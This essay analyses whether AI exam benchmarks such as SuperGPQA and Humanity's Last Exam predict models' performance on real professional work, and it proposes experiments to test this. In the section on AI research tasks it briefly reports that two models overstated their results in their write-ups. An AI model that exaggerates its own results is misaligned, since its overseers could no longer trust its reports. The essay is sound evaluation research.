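The results from Humanity's First Exam are evidence against the claim that a high score in every field is sufficient for general intelligence, because success on difficult questions didn't guarantee success on easy ones. ARC Prize (2025) proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and the remaining errors suggest that this hadn't quite happened by November 2026. Dhar and colleagues add that errors on easy tasks make a model harder to rely on. A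 model that fails only the hardest tasks can have the same average as one that fails only trivial tasks, but it is much easier to rely on because its users can tell in advance where it will fail.

However, the results don't show that models are usually bad at simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues started from prompts on which at least one of five models had made a mistake in four tries, which excluded the many simple tasks that those models always got right. They also chose tasks that most people can do, but people may still make mistakes on them. And since the best models could solve every family of tasks within four tries, their failures were lapses in using an ability they had.

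Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to think helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. If the models had seen the pictures correctly but reasoned badly about them, more thinking should have helped more. No SuperGPQA score could have revealed this weakness, because the benchmark's makers removed the questions that needed a picture.

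## Do exam scores predict what models can do outside exams?

A test can predict an outcome well even if it leaves out much of what affects that outcome. University entrance exams don't measure whether students will attend lectures, but researchers can check whether applicants with higher scores later earn better grades. Psychologists call this criterion evidence. It gives people reason to trust a test when the scores predict a separately measured outcome, called the criterion.

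Criterion evidence matters most for the tracking claim, because if exam scores predict how well models do work that no exam contains, a rising score is a sign of wider progress. It also avoids some of the argument about definitions, since an accountant can judge a model's help with a tax return without deciding what intelligence is.

Exam scores can correlate with performance outside exams even when every model performs badly there, because a correlation depends on how the models compare with each other and not on how good they are. Suppose four models score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on an exam and complete 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of a set of freelance jobs. The correlation is 1, but the best model still fails at 96% of the jobs.

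### The check SuperGPQA's makers chose

*SuperGPQA* opens with a chart that compares the exam with rival benchmarks, partly by their correlation with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena.

Users' votes on model answers are a weak test of whether graduate-level exam scores predict performance elsewhere. For example, someone who asks how much a board will narrow as it dries usually doesn't know, so they can't tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one, though they can easily tell which is better laid out.

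Requests from the general public may also separate models poorly. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) drew on 4.5 million public chatbot conversations, a sizable share of them from the Arena. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b tied for first place on 500 random requests, but it led clearly on 143 tests built from requests about particular kinds of work, where the models' results were also further apart. A language model judged the answers in both cases.

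*TRUEBench* (2025) tests models as office assistants. Its rankings correlated at more than 0.9 with those of GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but at only 0.74 with the Arena's. TRUEBench marks answers as pass or fail, so it is more like an exam than the Arena's casual votes are. Still, the results suggest that an exam may be a better guide to office work than the Arena when the two disagree, and that an exam's agreement with the Arena is only weak evidence that the exam predicts such work.

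### Tests built from real jobs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides a much better criterion. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. A typical task comes with reference files, takes an expert about seven hours and requires a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Other experts then compare the model's work with a human's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, which covered 220 of the tasks, matching or beating the human in 47.6% of comparisons.

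Bean and colleagues call a test's relevance to real-world settings its ecological validity. GDPval has far more ecological validity than SuperGPQA, but it still resembles an exam in that the model receives complete instructions and has one chance to respond. The tasks don't require the model to find out what the client wants, talk to colleagues or use a company's own software.

GPT-5 was the best model at accuracy, which meant calculating correctly and following instructions carefully, but it lost to the human experts mainly because of formatting errors. A prompt telling it to check its layouts raised its win rate by five percentage points. Although a knowledge exam might have predicted GPT-5's accuracy, it could hardly have predicted these formatting errors.

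The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests AI agents on whole projects that freelancers had completed for clients. It comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam. In the first results, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Leading models were already scoring over 60% on SuperGPQA and about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam. Either score would have been far too high, even as a rough estimate of the share of freelance work that AI could do.

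### How strong are the correlations?

The largest comparison, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), used Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Ninety-six entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, though some entries were the same model at different reasoning settings. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval and a test of banking workflows, stand in for paid work. The other eight include GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Zhu hid the scores on one work benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks.

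Wan and colleagues had language models write cheap tests for 43 of GDPval's occupations, then checked whether ten models' scores on each test predicted their GDPval scores in the same occupation.

The table gives the main results. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictor accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Study | Predictor | Outcome | Entries compared | Result |
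|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Average of eleven other benchmarks | Each of four work benchmarks | 96 | R² of 0.77 |
| Zhu | Three summary scores from the other eleven | GDPval | 96 | R² of 0.88 |
| Wan and colleagues | Test written for one occupation | GDPval in that occupation | 10 | Average rank correlation of 0.67 |

The 0.88 is high, but exams may contribute little to it, because the eleven predictors include three other work benchmarks. A model's GDPval score might be easy to forecast from its results in banking workflows and computer terminals, with GPQA adding very little. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four work benchmarks at once would have been a more rigorous test, but didn't run it.

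In the same study, the work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, which supports using exams to predict performance on work tasks. But in an exploratory analysis that allowed for release date, GDPval and GPQA fell on different factors. On the factor for practical, multi-step work, GDPval had a weight of 0.84, Humanity's Last Exam 0.32 and GPQA 0.01. Zhu's rule, fixed in advance, supported only one factor, so the split is little more than a reason to suspect that GDPval and GPQA measure different abilities.

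Wan and colleagues' correlation of 0.67 is imprecise because it is based on only ten models. With that few, a correlation of 0.67 in a single occupation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces the uncertainty only partly, because the same ten models appear in all of them. The more useful result is that tests written for an occupation predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did in most comparisons. An exam probably predicts job performance better when its questions are about that job, which is a point in favour of SuperGPQA's breadth.

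*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found a weaker link. It compared multiple-choice tests of common sense with practical tasks that should need the same skills, and found that the tests predicted performance on the tasks unevenly. Corrected versions of the tests ranked models in much the same order and weren't substantially better predictors. Correcting an exam's answer key therefore may not make it better at predicting what models can do outside the exam.

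In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) concludes that traditional rankings poorly predict how well models do office work. He gave 35 model configurations routine jobs with files, spreadsheets and databases, changing the details each time so that no model could have memorised the answers. Newer Llama and Qwen models didn't always beat older ones, although they usually do on exams. Roig works for Kamiwaza, which is promoting the benchmark as a standard, and nearly all the models he tested were open. The only commercial one was a small version of Claude. The study gives businesses good reason to be wary of choosing a small open model by its exam score, but it provides little evidence about the best models.

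### Release dates flatter the exam

Release dates can inflate these correlations, just as they inflate the correlations between exams. In the made-up figures below, each year's models beat the previous year's on both measures, and the correlation between exam scores and completed jobs is 0.92.

| Model | Year of release | Exam score (%) | Jobs completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 15 |
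| B | 2024 | 30 | 5 |
| C | 2025 | 50 | 45 |
| D | 2025 | 60 | 35 |
| E | 2026 | 80 | 75 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 65 |

A business that used exam scores to choose between two models from the same year would pick the wrong one every time. The high correlation shows only that the 2026 models are better than the 2024 ones, which the business could have guessed from their release dates.

Time horizons are especially prone to this problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the horizon for software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months, and other kinds of task, including GPQA's science questions, showed broadly similar trends. At that rate, the horizon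 grows more than a thousandfold in six years. Anything else that rose steadily over the same period, such as the number of people using chatbots, would also correlate strongly with the horizon.

A combined capability score predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.75, according to a blogger's notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62, but none of them shared more than 13 models with METR's data. Epoch AI, which reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, warns that METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that models so far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* adds that this wide range helps explain high correlations even on benchmarks where current models differ.

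Dates don't explain everything, however. In Zhu's study, release date and model size accounted for 46% of the variation on the work benchmarks, compared with 77% for the average of the other benchmarks. The scores therefore carried a good deal of information that the calendar didn't. (Statistical corrections for the time trend, like those in Krakauer's study, also leave much of the correlation in place.)

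The evidence that exam scores predict other abilities is much weaker for models released close together, which are the ones most buyers compare. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor on Humanity's Last Exam but did worse on tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the main component of benchmark scores captures only about half of their variance, so models with similar overall scores can differ considerably on a particular job.

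### When the outcome is badly measured

A weak correlation isn't always the exam's fault. If a university marked essays by throwing dice, no entrance exam could predict the grades. The standard formula for this effect is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the exam × reliability of the outcome)

Reliability here means how closely two separate measurements of the same thing correlate. If the true correlation between exam ability and job performance is 0.9, but the exam has a reliability of 0.95 and the job performance measure has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be only about 0.68.

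Tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, are often unreliable. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an examination of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. On one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, presumably because the correct outcome was often to leave the booking unchanged. Many such tests also use a language model to play the customer, and changing that model moved success rates by up to nine points.

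GDPval doesn't use a simulated customer, but its human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Some of the data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* come from outside testers who ran different models with different supporting software, so part of the apparent difference between models may come from how carefully they were set up.

Defenders of exams could reasonably blame these problems for a correlation of only 0.67. But the problems can't explain a success rate as low as 2.5%, because noisy grading wouldn't bring a capable freelancer's rate down that far.

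### Did exams foretell research?

The strongest evidence that exam scores predict what models can do outside exams is the later performance of the top-scoring models. Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026) that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day, and the model's average cost was under $3. The graders initially marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

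In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the year's most important result in his field so far.

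Nobody had written down a proof of VP ≠ VNP before, so these results rule out the most dismissive explanation of exam scores, that models do well only because they have read the answers. The same companies' models had risen from under 10% to over 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, so whatever raised the scores didn't prevent the models from becoming good at research, and it may well have helped.

The claim that exam scores predict achievements is stronger, because a forecast has to say beforehand which score leads to which achievement. "Humanity's Last Exam" warned that a high score alone would not suggest an ability to do research. Earlier exams would have misled anyone who took high scores as a sign that major proofs were imminent. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU in March 2023, and the proofs came more than three and a half years later from very different models.

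The successes also lack a comparison group. Showing that exam scores predict research results would require giving the same problems to models of about the same age with different exam scores. One model's score of 49 out of 50 can't provide that comparison, and neither can a list of famous proofs, which leaves out the problems that the models tried and failed to solve.

Like exam questions, the physics calculations and the proofs involve problems that someone else states, with a definite way to tell whether the answer is right. Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied versions of their proofs that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify. It isn't surprising that models which got better at hard questions with short answers also got better at harder questions with long ones. Scores on a difficult mathematics exam such as FrontierMath were probably a decent early sign that models would produce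 these proofs. It is much harder to see how scores on SuperGPQA's questions about dance or animal husbandry could have been an early sign of them.

### Where high scores didn't carry over

Models have done much worse when part of the job was deciding what to try. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI, and compared their results with those of a recent human method that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their improvement is hard to interpret.

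A few months earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet it recovered less than a sixth of the gain human researchers had made on a problem in AI research. An exam score does not predict which of these a model can do. But this was a single research problem, and the models might have done better on a different one.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released a broader test, GDPx, in early November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law, finance and materials science. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). It had also come first on HLE-Diamond, with 68%, but that score would have been far too high as an estimate of how many GDPx tasks it could do.

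The GDPx scores rose quickly. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4% by 26 November. Gemini 4 Carbon came fifth with 10.9%, even though it had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall.

SemiAnalysis wanted tasks that leading models would rarely solve, so its scores are low partly because of how it chose the tasks, as with Humanity's Last Exam, and the 19% figure doesn't mean that AI can do only 19% of professional work. Safety filters also stopped some models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. In law and finance, a response earned either full marks or nothing, and at launch almost every model scored zero. Models that would easily pass a law exam got no credit for legal work that might have been mostly right. A client who needs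 a complete and correct contract may well prefer that standard, but the resulting scores aren't comparable with accuracy on separate questions.

The GDPx results show that a model can score high on an exam and still fail most of a set of hard professional tasks, which counts against the sufficiency claim. The results don't establish that exam scores fail to rank models.

### Questionnaires and knowledge exams

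Jung and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example of a test that ranks models in the wrong order. In their experiment, models that gave more sexist or racist answers on questionnaires tended to behave in less sexist or racist ways. If the same were true of exams, models with higher scores would tend to do worse at work.

There are good reasons to expect exam scores to be more predictive than answers to attitude questionnaires. On a questionnaire, a model describes itself, and a developer can train it to give acceptable descriptions without changing what it does. A chemistry exam requires the model to do some chemistry. Apart from leaks, lucky guesses and cues in the options, it can answer correctly only by knowing the subject or working out the answers. Exam scores also correlate positively with scores on work benchmarks.

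Jung and colleagues' questionnaires would have passed a check based only on the tests' own results. Strong correlations among SuperGPQA's disciplines likewise can't replace comparing its scores with something outside the exam. The risk of misleading scores is greatest where exam questions come close to self-description. For instance, a model that correctly answers a question about research ethics may still exaggerate its own results, as both models did in Epoch AI's study.

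### What about farms and textile mills?

SuperGPQA stands out mainly because it covers agriculture, light industry and service trades, so the ideal check on its scores would be how well models do jobs in those fields. There is very little evidence about that.

GDPval includes only sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP, which excludes agriculture, at about 1%. It also requires at least 60% of an occupation's tasks to be digital, which would exclude most farm work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, a set of 83 longer tasks that adds 36 occupations, such as environmental scientist and purchasing manager, but the paper's results use only the original GDPval tasks. GDPx concentrates on fields where its makers expect the most advanced models to earn the most money.

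Wan and colleagues can generate tests for all 1,016 occupations in a US government database, including farm and factory jobs. But they could check them only against GDPval, which covers fewer than 5% of those occupations. Real conversations don't cover the rest, since their search of public ones found enough requests for only 143 of 2,087 work activities. They also cite an estimate that mathematics and programming receive about 40% of benchmarking effort, although related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs.

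None of these studies compares a model's score in agronomy or textile engineering with its performance at the corresponding work. We can guess that a model with a higher agronomy score will usually give better advice about crops, because models that are better at one thing are usually better at most others, but we don't know how much better the advice will be. An agronomist who visits a farm has to notice that the leaves are yellow on only one side of the field, ask what the farmer sprayed there last year and decide whether a soil test is worth the money. SuperGPQA's agronomy questions instead give the relevant facts in a sentence or two and list the correct answer with about nine wrong ones.

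## Which tests would settle the disagreement?

Researchers could test whether models with higher agronomy scores give better farm advice, but nobody has done so. No experiment could settle other parts of the disagreement, because two people can agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI.

Suppose a model scores 95% in all 285 subfields but forgets every conversation as soon as it ends. It would get zero for long-term memory storage under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, so it wouldn't be an AGI. It might be one under OpenAI's economic definition, if software around the model kept notes that were good enough for most paid work. A test could show whether the notes were good enough, but it couldn't settle which definition to use.

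Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels of measurement: a broad idea, an explicit definition of it, an instrument such as an exam, and the individual results. They argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from the broad idea to the instrument. *SuperGPQA* does this by going from AGI to an exam without defining AGI.

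Two people who disagree about whether these benchmarks show progress toward artificial general intelligence can each write down how well they expect a model to do on the same new tasks. If their predictions match, they disagree only about what the term means.

### What would count against each claim

| Claim | Evidence against it | What depends on the definition of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Someone or something with general intelligence scores badly | Whether the standard is one adult or a panel of specialists |
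| Sufficiency | A model with a high score fails at tasks an AGI should manage | Which tasks those are |
| Tracking | Among models of the same age, higher scores don't go with better results on new tasks | Which new tasks matter |
| Diagnosis | A weak field catches up once the model has the missing facts | Which abilities count as general |

The dispute over whether passing such a benchmark is necessary for artificial general intelligence is mostly about which standard to use. If the standard is a panel of specialists and the pass mark is the panel's score, then passing is necessary by definition, and the factual question is what the panel would score.

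If a model fails at professional work, defenders of the sufficiency claim can always say that its exam score wasn't high enough, so they should name the required score in advance. Experiments can do the most to settle the tracking and diagnosis claims, which are mainly factual.

### Matching evidence to claims

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for working out what evidence a claim needs. The first step is to decide whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on questions from a particular algebra textbook, or something abstract, such as reasoning. If the test samples a directly measurable skill, it's enough to show that the questions cover the material and that the result holds in other settings. A claim about reasoning also needs evidence that scores agree with other measures of reasoning and don't simply reflect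 memorised knowledge.

Salaudeen and colleagues examine three claims based on GPQA scores. The narrowest is that AI systems can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A broader claim is that they can answer such questions without being given answer choices, and the broadest is that they have general reasoning abilities that extend beyond human specialisms. GPQA's expert-written questions help support the narrowest claim. For the broadest, the researchers find it unclear whether the test measures reasoning or knowledge. They also note that the GPQA paper offers no evidence that scores predict later performance.

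*SuperGPQA*'s statement about AGI can be divided in the same way. The exam directly supports the claim that DeepSeek-R1 would answer about 62% of similar questions correctly. It gives some support to the claim that the model lacked graduate-level knowledge in many fields. The claim that the model was a considerable way from AGI needs a definition of AGI, a comparison with humans and evidence about abilities the exam doesn't test.

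The method is mainly useful for identifying which study is missing. It doesn't set a threshold for how much evidence is enough, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of GPQA as subjective.

### Giving the model a textbook

An open-book test of a niche field could have four steps:

1. Ask the model several hundred wood science questions without any documents.
2. Ask them again with an unrelated textbook in the prompt, to see how much a long prompt changes the score by itself.
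3. Ask them again with a wood science textbook, after removing any passages that state the answers.
4. Do the same for physics, with a physics textbook in the third step.

If weak fields reveal a missing general ability, wood science should stay well behind physics even when the model can consult the textbooks, whereas most of the gap should close if the cause is missing facts. For the question about the drying board, the textbook would supply the 30% threshold but not the answer of 5.3 mm.

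Li, Jin and colleagues ran a similar test on enzymes in *Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026). Five models had to give each enzyme's four-part classification code, out of 4,963 valid codes. Working from the protein's sequence and basic properties, no model got more than 16% of the codes completely right. With records of similar enzymes, the models got 70–76% right. When they had to reason step by step about the chemistry without the records, average accuracy fell from 6% to 4%.

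A simple vote among the codes of the most similar enzymes did as well overall as the models, so this result is weaker evidence that the models lacked facts than it looks. The models did much better than the vote when the records were misleading and much worse on enzymes with several functions. A high open-book score can therefore come partly from copying, so the tester should remove passages that state the answers.

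*NanoKnow* (2026) tests small models whose training data is public. The models did much better when given a passage from that data that contained the answer. They did better still with the passage that the question writers had used, which the paper likens to an answer booklet rather than a textbook. The first result shows that a model may fail to recall something it has read, so if a textbook closes the gap in wood science, the model may still have seen the facts in training.

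A textbook also contains worked examples, so a higher score with one wouldn't prove that the model had lacked only facts. The tester could check this by supplying only a list of definitions and constants. Neither test would show whether the model could learn wood science permanently.

### How many questions a field needs

Suppose a tester wants to detect a five-point difference between two fields when accuracy is around 60%. The usual standards are 5% significance, which limits how often luck alone produces a positive result, and 80% power, which means detecting a real difference of this size four times out of five. These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of questions per field:

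*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 1,500

Detecting a five-point difference in scores in every one of SuperGPQA's 285 subfields would take about 1,500 questions per subfield, or about 427,500 in total, 16 times as many as the exam has. The smallest subfields have only 50 questions each, so a difference there would have to be about 27 points to have the same chance of being detected.

Such a test is feasible for a single field. *OenoBench* (2026) has more than 3,200 questions about wine alone. About half are labelled as solvable without a source, and the rest depend on a source text. The models scored an average of 33 points higher on the first group, which is partly true by definition. With that gap, changing the mix from 50:50 to 65:35 would move the average by about five points. Two fields could therefore differ by five points only because their examiners chose different mixes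 of questions.

Comparing the same model's answers with and without a textbook takes fewer questions. If giving the model the textbook changed 10% of its answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, about 470 questions would be enough to detect the net gain of five points. Checking whether the gain was five points larger in wood science than in physics would take about twice as many questions in each field.

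These figures also assume random sampling, which Bean and colleagues found in only 17.1% of the papers they reviewed.

### Training on one field's facts

Another experiment would test which scores change when a model is taught more about one field. A researcher would make two copies of a model and train one on a large collection of textile engineering texts and the other on the same amount of general text. Both copies would then take the exam in every subfield.

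Researchers could train a model on textile engineering alone and then retest it on the whole exam. If the exam measures a general ability that studying any field strengthens, scores should also rise in other subjects, starting with related ones such as polymer chemistry. If it measures factual knowledge of each field separately, only the textile engineering score should rise, which is the result that critics of the general-ability claim should expect.

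A gain confined to textile engineering would show that a developer can close the gap there without changing anything general, which would be enough to undermine the diagnosis claim for that field. A defender could fairly object that it wouldn't show that models lack general ability, since people who study textiles don't get better at law either.

The closest existing studies trained models to reason rather than teaching them facts. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

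- *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that gains could pass between mathematics and programming but hardly reached fields with less structured problems.
- *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on logic problems raised accuracy on a logic test to about 97%, while training on mathematics or science left it at roughly 30%.
- *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, programming and science did benefit from training in other fields, though mostly on the easier tests.

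*When Domains Interact* suggests that logic problems were rare in the model's original training data. The study of cross-domain training attributes the gains in mathematics, programming and science to abilities the model already had from its original training. If both are right, training in reasoning helps most in fields that the original training data covered well, and should help little in niche fields.

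Repeating the experiment with several models would guard against a chance result. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) offers a template. It trained four models on management research alone and tested each on seven other fields. Researchers would also have to allow for the number of comparisons, because at a 5% significance level about 14 of the 284 other subfields would appear to change by chance alone.

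### Asking about new results

A model can't have memorised a result that nobody had published when its training data ended. Specialists in a niche field could collect such results and write questions about them that a colleague could answer from older knowledge. They would also write questions of similar difficulty about older results. The model and specialists who hadn't read the new papers would answer both sets without consulting any documents.

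If the model relies mainly on recall, its score should fall much more than the specialists' score between the old questions and the new ones. If it can apply general principles, both scores should fall by similar amounts. The comparison with specialists is needed because new results may be harder to work out.

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on unpublished physics calculations suggests that it would do well in that field, but physics has a great deal of written material. A similar test in wood science or textile engineering would be much better evidence of its ability in niche fields.

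Writing new questions takes a lot of work, and they don't stay new, as Epoch AI found with its training-method task. Invented material stays new until someone publishes it. Dou and colleagues invented a legal system for their benchmark, but each background text and its tasks took experts about 20 hours, or about 10,000 hours for all 500. Their benchmark also tests learning from a supplied text, not what a model can work out from its existing knowledge.

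An easier test is to change old questions. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to problems from a graduate economics exam without changing the correct answers. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, and the drop was no smaller for reasoning models. The paper attributes the drop to models recognising familiar patterns instead of working through the economics. But red herrings also mislead students, so we can't tell how much of the drop is peculiar to models unless students take both versions.

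### Predicting work from exam scores

The tracking claim needs a forecast that somebody makes before seeing the outcome. Existing studies have compared exam and work scores after the fact, or have used as few as ten models. A stronger study would have five steps:

1. Choose models from many companies and group them by the quarter in which they came out.
2. Record their exam scores and publish a forecast of how they will rank at work.
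3. Collect new tasks, such as questions that farmers sent to an advisory service last month.
4. Have experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
5. Compare each model only with others from the same quarter.

Defenders of the tracking claim should predict that, among models released in the same quarter, those with higher exam scores will also do better outside the exams. If SuperGPQA's breadth is useful, a model's agronomy score should also predict the quality of its farm advice better than its total score does. Critics should predict that most of the relationship between exam scores and other performance will disappear when models of the same age are compared.

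Finding enough models would be difficult. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. As Reynolds points out, repeated answers from one model don't count as additional models. Versions of the same model at different reasoning settings add little for the same reason, so the study would probably have to combine results from several quarters.

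The outcome also needs reliable grading. Caban surveyed 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of grader agreement that corrected for chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, so raw agreement can be high even when the grades are meaningless.

Reynolds recommends deciding in advance which results would support a claim, which would defeat it and which would leave it unresolved. A small study could easily produce a range of plausible correlations that includes both zero and 0.6. That would leave the claim unresolved, and critics shouldn't treat it as evidence that exams fail to predict work.

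### Giving people the same exam

Researchers could give SuperGPQA the human baseline it lacks by choosing 20 subfields and testing three groups on the same questions: specialists in each subfield, experts from other fields, and non-specialists with access to a library.

If the 38 points DeepSeek-R1 missed reflect a gap between the model and people, the specialists should score around 90% or more. A critic might expect them to score closer to the 65% that specialists scored on GPQA. Several models would then be level with them or ahead.

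Giving the exam to experts from other fields and to non-specialists with a library would help to explain the scores. If the experts from other fields did much better than guessing, that would support the idea that general principles carry over into unfamiliar subjects. GPQA's results suggest that they wouldn't, but GPQA covers only three sciences. If the non-specialists nearly matched the specialists, the exam would mostly be testing access to facts.

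With 50 questions in each subfield and three people from each group answering every question, the study would need 9,000 answers. At half an hour per answer, that is 4,500 hours of work, or $225,000 at $50 an hour.

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. They would test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and report the percentage the system outperforms. Such a sample suits tests of attention or memory, but most people in it would be guessing on SuperGPQA. The right comparison group depends on the definition of AGI.

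Researchers should fully describe whichever group they choose. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, reports should include the number of participants, their qualifications, how testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers who report no human comparison should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports with the standard and found noticeable differences.

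Even a well-reported study would have limits. A wood scientist who works on glue may know little about drying, so one specialist's score could understate what the field knows. Participants may not try hard unless their pay depends on accuracy. Specialists would also dispute some of the official answers, though recording their objections would help find errors in the answer key.

### Who could run the tests

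| Test | Who could run it | What developers would have to release |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | A university or testing company | Whether the textbook was in the training data |
| Training on one field | Developers, or universities using open-weights models | The model's weights and, ideally, its training data |
| New results | Specialists working with a testing company | The date when the training data ends, including later stages of training |
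| Predicting work | Independent researchers working with employers | The exact model version, its answer to each exam question and notice of any changes |
| Human comparison | A university or survey company | The instructions and tools behind the published scores |

Reynolds argues that neither developers nor the organisations using their models can supply all the evidence on their own. A developer knows exactly which version took the exam, but only a farm advisory service can see what farmers ask and whether the advice worked. If the developer updates the model halfway through the study, the exam score and the farm results may come from different versions.

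Researchers need to know which questions a model got right, not just its total score. Developers could give an independent auditor access to the individual answers without publishing the questions. Burnell and colleagues also want a third party to check the tasks and the results.

The human comparison depends least on developers. Researchers already have SuperGPQA's questions and a public record of how 49 models answered each one, so they could begin by recruiting people.
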